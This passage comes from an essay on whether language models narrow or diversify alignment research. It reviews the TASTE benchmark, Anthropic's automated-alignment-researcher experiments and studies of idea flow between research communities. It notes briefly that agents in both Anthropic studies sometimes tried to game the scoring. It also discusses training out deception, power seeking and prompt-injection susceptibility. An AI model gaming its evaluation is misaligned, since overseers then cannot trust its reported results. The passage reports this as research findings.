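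Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers agree with these answers 77 per cent of the time. Few people had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team usually had to combine one person's score for the first with another's for the second. The estimate also depends on which pairs the team dropped to enforce the limit, and other choices would have put it between 70 and 82 per cent. In a summary of the work, Baig and colleagues report that a stricter method, which counts only cases where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent but covers just 50 of the pairs. A single researcher supplied about 40 per cent of the right answers.

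### How the models did

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' answers 60 per cent of the time. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59 per cent. Several models that do very well on other tests were close to chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 at 51 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 48 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41 per cent.

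With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the ranking means very little. Even the top score could be partly luck. If 19 people each flipped a coin 92 times, the luckiest would get at least 55 heads, or 60 per cent, about half the time. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than chance. Its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

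The result may understate how well models can help someone choose between agendas. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, close to the researchers' 76, but only 31 per cent on pairs that answered the same question. Its low score seems to have arisen because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. When the team hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on same-question pairs. A newcomer comparing interpretability with control is comparing answers to different questions, on which Fable 5 did better. But hiding the questions lowered its score on different-question pairs to 61 per cent, so this advantage depends partly on the model seeing the questions.

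The wording of the request also mattered. The main scores come from asking each model to predict what a particular researcher preferred. When the team instead asked for the model's own opinion, which is closer to what a newcomer would do, Opus 5's score rose from 51 to 62 per cent and Sonnet 5's fell from 52 to 46. For some models, swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability they gave to each by as much as 25 points. Two researchers who ask about the same two projects could therefore get different advice because they listed them in a different order.

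One of Baig and colleagues' less prominent results bears directly on unusual agendas. They had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more novel. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel, with moderate correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. The models' own preferences had almost no relation to novelty (between −0.22 and 0.12). They followed the models' ratings of importance, which did little to predict the researchers' choices. The models seem to have been able to recognise new ideas but not to have favoured them when choosing between proposals.

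### Agreement with researchers is not proof of being right

A perfect score on TASTE would show only that a model could predict what these ten researchers prefer. Nobody has checked whether the proposals they prefer lead to better research, since the projects exist only on paper. The researchers came from two organisations in the same community and had instructions to judge as mentors in Anthropic's fellowship programme would. The top score was for ideas that would make a good post on Anthropic's alignment blog. A model that learned this standard perfectly might be very useful to the fellowship programme, but it would also make it easy to spread one company's view of the alignment problem.

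The proposals are all empirical and come mainly from control, scalable oversight and the study of deliberately misaligned models. TASTE therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a model can compare work in these areas with agent foundations. A model wrote every proposal, and the selection favoured those that resembled human-written proposals. Baig and colleagues say that this improved quality but reduced novelty. The test therefore contains few of the unusual proposals where a model's bias towards familiar ideas would do the most harm.

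The TASTE paper suggests using its test to check methods of training better research judgement, and says future models could close the gap with people. The test includes models released up to July 2026, and newer ones may already do better. But if developers train models on researchers' preferences, the models will learn the researchers' mistakes along with their skill. Bowkis and colleagues expect such training to leave mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A rising score would then be good evidence that models give the same advice as experienced researchers, but much weaker evidence that the advice is good.

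### One mistake or ten

Even if a model's advice is as good as a person's, it matters how many people rely on the same source. Suppose that ten researchers must choose between two directions, only one of which is sound, and that any model or person picks the sound one with probability 0.6. If all ten follow one model, the probability that they are all wrong is 0.4. If each relies on her own judgement and their mistakes are independent, that probability falls to 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000.

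On average, six researchers choose the sound direction in either case. But with diminishing returns, having six people there every time is better than having ten people there six times out of ten. Using the earlier formula for success, the two fields do as follows:

all follow one model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.8^10) = 0.54

each judges alone: 1 − 0.88^10 = 0.72

A researcher who judges alone has a 0.6 chance of choosing the sound direction and then a 0.2 chance of solving the problem, which gives a 0.12 chance of success and a 0.88 chance of failure. If each of the ten researchers flipped a coin instead, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 0.65, so in this example they would do better to choose at random than to all follow a model that is right 60 per cent of the time.

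Independent opinions are valuable even to researchers who want to concentrate on one direction. If the ten researchers form their opinions independently, vote on a direction for everyone, and flip a coin when they tie, they choose the sound direction 73 per cent of the time. That falls to 60 per cent if they have all consulted the same model.

The comparison reverses when a direction needs a critical mass of researchers. Suppose the correct direction has no chance of success with fewer than eight people and a 0.9 chance with eight or more. The researchers who follow the model then succeed with probability 0.54. The independent researchers succeed with probability only 0.15, because eight of them rarely choose the correct direction. They could solve this by voting first and then all working on the majority's choice.

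Human researchers read the same papers and learn from the same supervisors, so their mistakes are not independent. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share biases, and argue that AI agents with the same weights and training data would add further correlations. Their argument is about agents that produce research, but it also applies to a model that gives advice.

### The comparison with how researchers choose now

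A defender of convergence can accept these calculations and reply that alignment research doesn't have the option of ten independent judges. Researchers now choose what to work on under the influence of job openings, funders and a small number of senior people, all of which can lead many of them to the same choice for poor reasons. A model that is sometimes wrong would still help if it guided researchers better than these influences do.

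The reply gets some support from TASTE, which found that researchers agreed only about 53 per cent of the time before discussion. Two people who judge independently would agree that often if each were right with probability 0.62. (Two people who share biases could agree that often and be right less often.) On that reading, a researcher's first impression of a proposal is not very reliable, and a model would not have to be brilliant to improve on it. Fable 5's 60 per cent is not directly comparable, though, because it comes from pairs that a researcher had found easy to tell apart, and other researchers reached 77 per cent on those pairs.

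A model that everyone follows also has to be more accurate than a model that advises one person. In the example with diminishing returns, it would have to be right about 81 per cent of the time to match ten independent researchers who are each right 60 per cent of the time. If those researchers all followed the same opinion half the time and judged independently the other half, the model would need to be right only 70 per cent of the time. The defender's reply is therefore stronger when researchers already copy each other more.

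Models can also improve people's judgement without choosing for them. About a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE arose because someone had misread a proposal or did not know about earlier work. A model could point out both kinds of error to a selection panel and leave its members to disagree about the rest, which would preserve much of their independence.

Fellowship programmes could test the defender's claim, because they choose new projects every few months. Baig and colleagues describe one small trial that tested a model's ideas rather than its judgement. In December 2025 they entered two AI-written proposals, picked by hand from 40, in a real selection for Anthropic's programme without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. To test judgement, a programme could have a model and a panel each rank the same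 proposals, fund some projects that only the model favoured and some that only the panel favoured, and compare the results a year later. Researchers from several camps would have to make the comparison without knowing whether the model or the panel had chosen each project.

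## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

A trial that compares a model's choice of projects with a panel's would take at least a year, because people do research slowly. Experiments on automated alignment researchers are much quicker, because an experimenter can start a team of agents, log every idea they propose, and start another team with different instructions a few days later. Researchers at Anthropic have done this in two studies that also measured how varied the ideas were. In the first study, agents did much better when they started in different directions, but in the second this made no detectable difference.

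### Nine agents on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes the first experiment. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, a model has to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The weak model labels many such pairs, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model learns from the labels.

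The score is called "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and C is its accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose that W is 60 per cent, S is 75 and C is 80. The PGR is then 15/20, or 0.75. A score of 0 means that the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

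Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents because they worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods rather than only tune existing ones.

The nine agents shared their findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. Each got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine got no starting directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, this team quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though it still reached almost three times the human score.

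Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, including data filtering, ensembles and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They calculated the entropy of the agents' distribution across these families at each moment. Nine agents in nine different families would score log2 9, or about 3.17 bits. Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few families, such as self-training, and the entropy collapsed. Giving the agents directions prevented this.

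Whether variety caused the better score is less clear. The directions also gave the agents information, and a hint to use interpretability tools might have helped even if all nine agents had received it. A third team whose agents all received the same direction would have tested this. The comparison also rests on one team of each kind. The error bands in the report come from resampling the agents within a team, and since those agents read each other's findings, the bands don't measure how much a second team's score might have differed. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls the different directions critical for success, but a comparison of two teams can't establish that.

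A side test gives some further evidence that Claude's ideas are narrow by default. When the researchers had it write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the ideas were heavily skewed towards self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this, and agents that worked from the pool did much worse than agents given vague directions. Wen and colleagues report this pattern from their development logs and have not confirmed it at full scale.

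The agents' methods only partly carried over to other settings. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but it improved the score by only half a point, well within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, noticeably below the top score. The researchers made only one attempt, with a simple scoring procedure, so other methods might do better.

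The small models may also have made some good directions look bad. Methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed in the experiment, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable models. Agents guided by the score would drop such methods even if they would be useful later.

### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, appeared in August 2026. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train one fault out of a small open-weight model. The ten faults included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusal to do something harmful). Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Its overall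 score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve.

Before the experiments started, four other agents surveyed the literature and wrote up each relevant method as a recipe that every agent could read. The agents also had a forum and a leaderboard. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

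Most teams converged strongly on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on work published in 2023. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper attributes this convergence to the dominant literature on each fault and calls the result a "method monoculture".

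However, the agents sometimes dropped the usual method when another performed better. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and switched to preference optimisation around the midpoint. This is close to evidence-led convergence, because a team that started with a different method could have run the same comparison and also chosen preference optimisation.

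Sycophancy is harder to classify. The agents probably favoured one approach from the start because of the literature, but they also had some reason to stay with it. A team restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6 per cent of the gap, compared with 26.4 per cent for the unrestricted team. Letting the agents also use a form of self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, raised the figure to 18.7 per cent. These were single runs, but the differences are large.

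The paper also reports that the breadth of the agents' ideas did not correlate with their scores. Across the ten faults, entropy declined only slightly while scores kept rising. An appendix offers an interpretation of the same curves that is more favourable to variety, since the agents achieved about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of a run, before most teams had settled on one mechanism. Both interpretations are uncertain because the curve plots the best score so far, which cannot fall, and the easiest gains usually come first however varied the ideas are. A better test would compare several teams that worked on the same fault but differed in how widely they explored.

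An experiment on jailbreaks comes closer to this. Experienced safety researchers had proposed seven ideas for fixing the fault, and the experimenters set up three kinds of team, seven of each. Some teams got no human idea, some got one idea that all five agents shared, and some got five different ideas, one for each agent. An agent with a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could then change it or abandon it for something better.

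The experimenters sorted the agents' methods into eight families, so the entropy of a team's methods could be at most 3 bits. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 families, and teams with one shared idea started at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team, including those with no human ideas, were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families. Their scores were too close to tell apart, though the teams with no human ideas were slightly ahead.

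This is good evidence that different starting points do not keep a team varied for long under these conditions. It is much weaker evidence on whether lasting variety would help, because none of the teams stayed varied.

The human ideas may also have been more similar to the agents' own than one would expect. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea had the same core mechanism, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives to a neutral question. People who know the same literature as the agents will often propose what the agents would have tried anyway, which may be why 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not.

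The researchers also tried forcing the agents away from familiar methods. In two runs, a judge model with web search rated how surprising each proposal was on a scale of 1 to 100, and the agents could train only on proposals that scored above 60. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. On the benchmarks, the team with this filter did better than the team without it on sycophancy and about as well on power seeking.

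The results were mixed in audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke the fault in another. The novel method for reducing power seeking was far safer than the ordinary method, but the novel method for reducing sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and only slightly better than no training. Two runs are too few to show whether novelty helps on average. The agents could evidently find competitive methods outside the monoculture, but they did not look for them until the filter forced them to.

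### Why the two results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. The August column describes the jailbreak experiment, which is the closest match to the April experiment.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | weak-to-strong supervision | making a model resist jailbreaks |
| Agents per team | nine, Claude Opus 4.6 | five, Claude Opus 4.8 |
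| Access to earlier work | code for several earlier methods | a shared literature survey and web search |
| Sharing of results | forum and code | forum, code and leaderboard |
| Different starting points | vague directions | detailed human proposals |
| Variety during the run | lasted in the team with directions | soon fell in all teams |
| Teams of each kind | one | seven |

Some of the disagreement could be due to chance. The gap between the April teams was large (0.97 against less than 0.7), but nobody knows how much two identical teams would have differed. The August result is firmer, but only for human proposals given to agents that had also read a literature survey.

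The type of task is another plausible explanation. A team loses little when its members all choose the obvious method if that method works well. Sycophancy and jailbreaks are widely studied faults with established remedies, whereas the earlier methods for weak-to-strong supervision had reached only 0.23 after a week of tuning, so agents that settled on a familiar approach there had more to lose. This agrees with Kitcher's model, in which dividing effort among methods helps more when the favourite is less certain to succeed, but testing the explanation would require the same agents to work on several tasks of each type.

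The newer model might need less help because it is better at improving whatever method it settles on. It did not stay more varied on its own, since the August teams without human ideas also converged. No experiment has tested Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on the same task with and without directions, so this explanation can't be checked yet.

A literature survey could reduce convergence by offering every agent a broad range of methods, as a set of starting directions might, but it could also increase convergence by making the most popular method more prominent to all of them. In a test on sycophancy without internet access, a team with a survey closed 29.4 per cent of the gap and a team without one closed 20.7 per cent. But each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these two results did. Nobody tried different starting ideas without the survey.

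The starting points also differed in how specific they were. The April directions were vague, and detailed ideas had worked badly, according to the development logs. Each August agent received a complete proposal with instructions to build it first. Vague directions might have lasted longer, because an agent can keep following a broad suggestion after its first method fails.

Agents shared their results in both studies, so sharing alone cannot explain why the findings differ. It may well explain why agents with five different starting ideas soon converged, since every agent could see which method scored best and copy its code. When the August researchers removed the forum and leaderboard from one sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. This is weak evidence that sharing helps, and the test did not measure whether the agents' ideas became more varied without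 it.

Different starting points don't always keep agents from converging. In Deng and colleagues' experiment on product ideas, giving each session a different persona was enough to restore the variety. But the jailbreak agents converged despite starting from different places, probably because they shared a score, a leaderboard and a body of literature. Giving alignment researchers more varied first suggestions may therefore have only a brief effect if they all then consult the same model about the same results.

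### Good scores can hide a narrow search

Both Anthropic studies evaluate variety mainly by whether it improves the score the agents are trying to raise. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a study from universities in Canada and Abu Dhabi, shows what this can miss. It examines research loops in which a language model proposes a change to the code that trains or prompts another model, runs the new code, and keeps the change if a chosen measure improves. The loops ran for hundreds of rounds on four tasks, including training a small language model from scratch and teaching a model to solve school mathematics problems.

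The average difference between the texts of recent edits hardly changed over 500 rounds, but when He and colleagues grouped the edits by purpose, the number of groups fell by 50 to 70 per cent. They call this "algorithmic mode collapse". On one task, they also sorted the edits into nine kinds, such as changes to the learning rate, and the effective number of kinds in use fell from about 5.8 to 3.3 in 300 rounds. Edits by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all became less varied in this way. Making the model's choice of words more random hardly reduced the effect.

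By round 300, scores on the chosen measure had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as scores on related tests that the model had not been optimising. Some shortfall is natural, because a model that gets better at school mathematics won't necessarily improve as much on the science questions in one of the other tests. Comparing search methods on the same tests is more informative.

He and colleagues added two rules that kept the search varied without using any outside test. One favoured kinds of edit that had recently been rare, and the other rejected proposals too similar to recent ones. The share of the improvement that carried over to a final set of tests, which played no part in the loop, rose from 41 to 67 per cent, and the loop lost only about 1 per cent of its gain on the chosen measure. A third rule, which undid recent changes when a separate test showed the gains were not carrying over,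 brought the share to 74 per cent.

One version of the loop picked edits at random from a stock that the model had written at the start, and never adapted to the results. It made only about half as much progress as the ordinary loop on the chosen measure, but a larger share of that progress carried over to the separate tests, where its gains were between 81 and 98 per cent of the ordinary loop's. Much of what the ordinary loop learned from its results apparently helped only on the chosen measure.

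The August researchers found something similar when they gave a team a single benchmark for prompt injection, the fault of obeying instructions hidden in a document. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0 per cent on a second one, and it made the model worse on a third. Their main experiments required progress on several benchmarks at once, which may be why those methods carried over better. In all these experiments, the harm from converging depended on how well the score represented the real aim. (Agents in both Anthropic studies also sometimes tried to game the scoring.)

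### Research without an automatic score

All of this work is on problems whose solutions can be graded. Anthropic describes weak-to-strong supervision as "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success, and the August study depends on faults that already have public benchmarks.

A score can show that an unusual idea works even if no one found it promising. In the April study, agents succeeded, as measured by PGR, with several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of cheap experiments might therefore make up for a lack of "research taste", the ability to sense which ideas will work. Wen and colleagues ask whether research needs taste at all, or just diversity. Both suggestions assume that there is some way to identify the successes afterwards. Agent foundations has no comparable score, so its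 few researchers would have to read and judge a thousand varied proposals themselves.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp research tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have answers that experts can reliably check. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, though people can still judge some of them well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Two examples they give from alignment are deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable system, and combining many results into an overall estimate of whether a system is safe.

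Convergence makes the second task harder, because results that share an assumption can all be wrong at once. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers each provide evidence that a new model is safe, but all rely on one theory of how models behave. A reviewer who missed the shared assumption would be far too confident, even if each paper's stated uncertainty were correct.

Most sciences recover from shared mistakes by testing again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot depend on this process, because the test that exposes an error may be the release of a dangerous system. The argument is strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm. With present models, developers find faults after release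 and correct them.

The best evidence on how agents behave without a score comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave the central questions of two unpublished conference papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers from the original teams to review the results. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments.

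The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own initial approaches, but problems arose later. The agent working on personas planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It got some positive results from the first, dropped the other two without testing them, and ended its exploration after five hours.

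The agent working on tables tried a few ways of using the model's internal signals. When they failed, it concluded that no such signal would help, the same kind of mistake that critics of neural networks once made.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not change their approach. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

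Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also did not run teams of agents, so they did not measure collective diversity. They did find that a search can narrow without a leaderboard when an agent abandons its more ambitious ideas after weak tests. If many agents did this on open questions in alignment, they could produce many cautious papers and very little evidence about the directions they dropped.

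Even varied methods can share the same framing of the problem. All eleven method families in the April study are ways to learn from a weaker model's labels, with success measured by accuracy on a test set. A team could reach the maximum entropy without any agent examining whether this is a good model of people supervising a superintelligent system. Anthropic also ran both studies, sells the agents they tested, and used Claude models to sort the ideas into families. Work by He and colleagues offers some outside support for the finding that agents narrow their search. Anthropic has published the code for its experiments, so other groups could repeat them with different agents and judges.

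Automated researchers may affect the variety of alignment research most by helping some agendas more than others. Post-training has benchmarks, so an agent can try hundreds of fixes there in two days. The learning-theoretic agenda has nothing comparable. If funders and newcomers judge agendas by how quickly they produce results, the agendas with measurable results will gain an even larger share of money and people, however diverse each team of agents is. Wen and colleagues hope for the opposite, that handing well-specified problems to agents will free people for "the vaguer, riskier bets". That depends on whether employers and funders will pay for that work when the same money would buy steady, measurable progress.

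## The argument that models carry ideas between research groups

An agenda that loses people can still influence the field if researchers elsewhere take up its ideas. The other main reply to the worry about unusual agendas is that language models make this easier, because a researcher can ask a model about work she would never have read. This reply works only if research groups currently miss useful ideas from one another, models can convey those ideas accurately, and people who receive them keep their own.

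### How separate the groups are

The largest measurement concerns the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers containing at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard those that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, and scored each author the same way across all of that author's papers. Only 9.5 per cent of the papers used terms from both lists.

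Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. They report that 83.1 per cent of the links joined two people on the same side. If people in two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

The divide is probably real, but this comparison exaggerates it. A shared paper counts towards both co-authors' scores, so they will often land on the same side even if they don't prefer to work with people on their own side. The study's statistical checks don't remove this effect. About half of the 4,564 authors in the network had also used terms from both lists. The published percentages are exactly consistent with one another if the count covers only links within safety, within ethics and between the two, which suggests that the count either left these authors out or assigned each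 of them to a side.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the two communities depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the community labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this dependence is unrelated to the divide.

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people can read each other's work without writing papers together. Their data also leave out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears, and don't measure how far apart the agendas within alignment are.

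*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a field with its own funders, training programmes and forums, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. The article also cites a paper that compares research on scheming with the ape language studies of fifty years ago, in which confirmation bias and insularity misled well-meaning scientists. These are anecdotes and opinions, but a well-informed outsider could prevent waste such as the reinvention of methods.

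### What a model could carry

A language model might carry ideas between research groups, as an outsider would. Its training text includes work from every camp that publishes, and a user can ask it to explain one group's idea in another group's vocabulary. The user can also ask basic questions without embarrassment, and the answers don't come from a rival. A control researcher who would never spend a week reading about AI ethics might spend ten minutes asking a model about it.

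Roytburg and Miller point out that scalable oversight, a safety topic, and accountability, an ethics topic, both concern how people can reliably supervise complex systems. Suppose a researcher in scalable oversight uses a weak model to check a strong one, and finds that the weak model approves too many wrong answers. She asks a chatbot whether anyone in AI ethics has met a similar problem. It describes a welfare office where an official must approve decisions made by software she can't inspect. The official approves nearly everything, because she knows only what the software shows her about each case. One remedy is to let claimants appeal, since they can correct what the software got wrong about their lives.

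The chatbot then restates this in the researcher's terms. The official is the weak supervisor, the software is the strong model, and the claimant is a third party with private information and a reason to report errors. She can now design an experiment in which she shows a second weak model some facts that the first one lacks, rewards it for each successful challenge, and counts how many wrong answers still get through.

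This translation keeps the technique but omits its original framing. A researcher who studies accountability would also ask who chose the software and who compensates a claimant after a wrongful refusal, and the experiment addresses neither question. Such a translation can still be useful. Kwa advised alignment researchers to apply their own methods to other camps' problems, and a model could help them find problems that suit those methods. It would do less to explain why another camp sees a different problem.

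Translation also doesn't help people who don't want to hear from other groups. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between safety and ethics are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". A researcher who thinks only their colleagues are worth talking to has no reason to ask a chatbot about other groups.

### Do people who use models read more widely?

Some evidence suggests that models do carry ideas between research groups. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted to three archives between January 2018 and June 2024. They searched the abstracts for word patterns typical of AI-assisted writing, and assumed that each author adopted a language model with the first paper that showed these patterns. They compared the author's references before and after that paper with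 those of similar authors who showed no sign of using a model.

Adopters became 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books, although the increase was not statistically significant in one of the archives. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and had a citation impact 2.34 per cent lower.

A second comparison used the February 2023 launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search engine with a built-in chatbot. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visitors from Bing with visitors from Google in one archive's records of 246 million views and downloads. After the launch, Bing's visitors opened books at a 26.3 per cent higher rate, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. The chatbot reached all Bing users at about the same time, so this result depends less on who chose to adopt a model, though the launch may also have attracted new users with different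 interests.

Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't establish cause and effect. A researcher might start using a model because she is entering an unfamiliar subject, in which case she would have cited different work anyway. The data also end before reasoning models and tools that search the literature at length became available. The figures don't show that ideas crossed from one group to another, since a young, little-cited paper may be by a close colleague. They also don't show that reading became more varied across all adopters, who might have been citing the same new papers.

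*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points the other way. It checked references that ten models produced themselves and looked up how often other papers had cited the real ones. The median was between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in the four fields it covered had between 50 and 100. This comparison overstates the models' bias, since people also cite famous papers more often. But it shows how status can affect a model's answers even without career incentives.

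The two results can both be right. Bing's chatbot searched the web, where it could find an obscure paper that matched the question. A model that answers from memory will most easily produce titles that many texts mention. So if somebody is looking for a research agenda that only three people work on, it could matter more whether the tool searches the web than which company made it.

### Outside ideas in a group that already talks

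In a 2024 experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, high exposure to ChatGPT's ideas raised collective diversity, which suggests how a model might help an insular group. Participants worked in chains of 20, each suggesting a creative use for an object such as a tyre after seeing some earlier ideas. In the chains without AI, everyone saw the six most recent ideas, and the suggestions became more alike as the chain went on. Adding many of ChatGPT's ideas to the examples more than cancelled this trend, while adding a few had little or no effect. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the AI ideas partly reset the convergence among people who had been copying each other.

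Alignment researchers who mostly read one another's posts are in a similar position to the participants in those chains. But those participants only saw AI ideas among other examples and did not ask a model for help.

Later experiments with mixed groups support the result. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI agents, or both wrote stories over many rounds. The AI-only network's stories were the most diverse at first but became less so. The mixed network's stories began about as diverse as the human network's and ended as the most diverse of the three. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) found something similar in a guessing game, where the AI agents' answers became less varied over time, while mixed groups kept a balance between variety and performance.

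Studies of people who work directly with a model mostly find the opposite. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six comparisons with 1,017 participants and found that ideas produced with AI help were less diverse by about 0.86 standard deviations, which is a large effect but comes from few comparisons. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* is closer to research because one of its two tasks was generating hypotheses. Diversity fell less in that study when the agents were more varied and when people and agents had more detailed exchanges.

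Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues argue in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) that the loss of diversity is not inevitable. People and models search in different ways, so mixed groups can be more diverse than groups of only people or only models.

How people use the model seems to matter a good deal. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote down an idea and then refined it with a model. Their ideas became less diverse when the model made suggestions or led the work, but not when it asked them questions. Together, these experiments suggest that a model widens a discussion when it adds a few outside ideas to what people already have, and narrows it when it supplies everybody's answer.

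### Broader careers and broader science

Experiments that last minutes can't show what happens over a career. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed the publications of 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. They published in an average of 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, which is 15.6 per cent more than the earlier trend would predict. The share who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4 per cent in 2022 to 35.5 per cent in 2025.

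The study also looked at science as a whole. After 2022, papers in the major fields were spread more evenly over some 3,000 topics. Scientists who published outside their own field went to a wider range of other fields, instead of crowding into a few popular ones. Individual breadth and collective diversity therefore rose together, which is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that chatbots are narrowing science. (The AI papers that Hao and colleagues found to be narrower mostly used older tools.)

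Whether language models caused the change is much less clear. Authors whose recent papers showed the most signs of AI writing were already working in more fields than other authors before 2023. The gap widened afterwards, even when Zheng and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between authors and for how much each author published. They interpret this as a mixture of selection and reinforcement, in which people who like to explore take up the tools and then explore more. New habits of remote collaboration after the pandemic and changes in funding may also have contributed.

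Some details are less encouraging for small alignment agendas, which depend on newcomers. The move towards unfamiliar literature was clearest among established scientists, while junior scientists hardly changed. The study's 26 fields are also far too broad to show a move from agent foundations to control.

Zheng and colleagues also found that when authors' papers showed many signs of AI writing, the range of fields in those papers depended less on having collaborators from those fields. Models may be letting people work across fields on their own, which would help a researcher who has no contacts in another camp. But a chatbot might miss a misunderstanding of that camp's work that a collaborator from the camp would notice.

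### Adding ideas or replacing them

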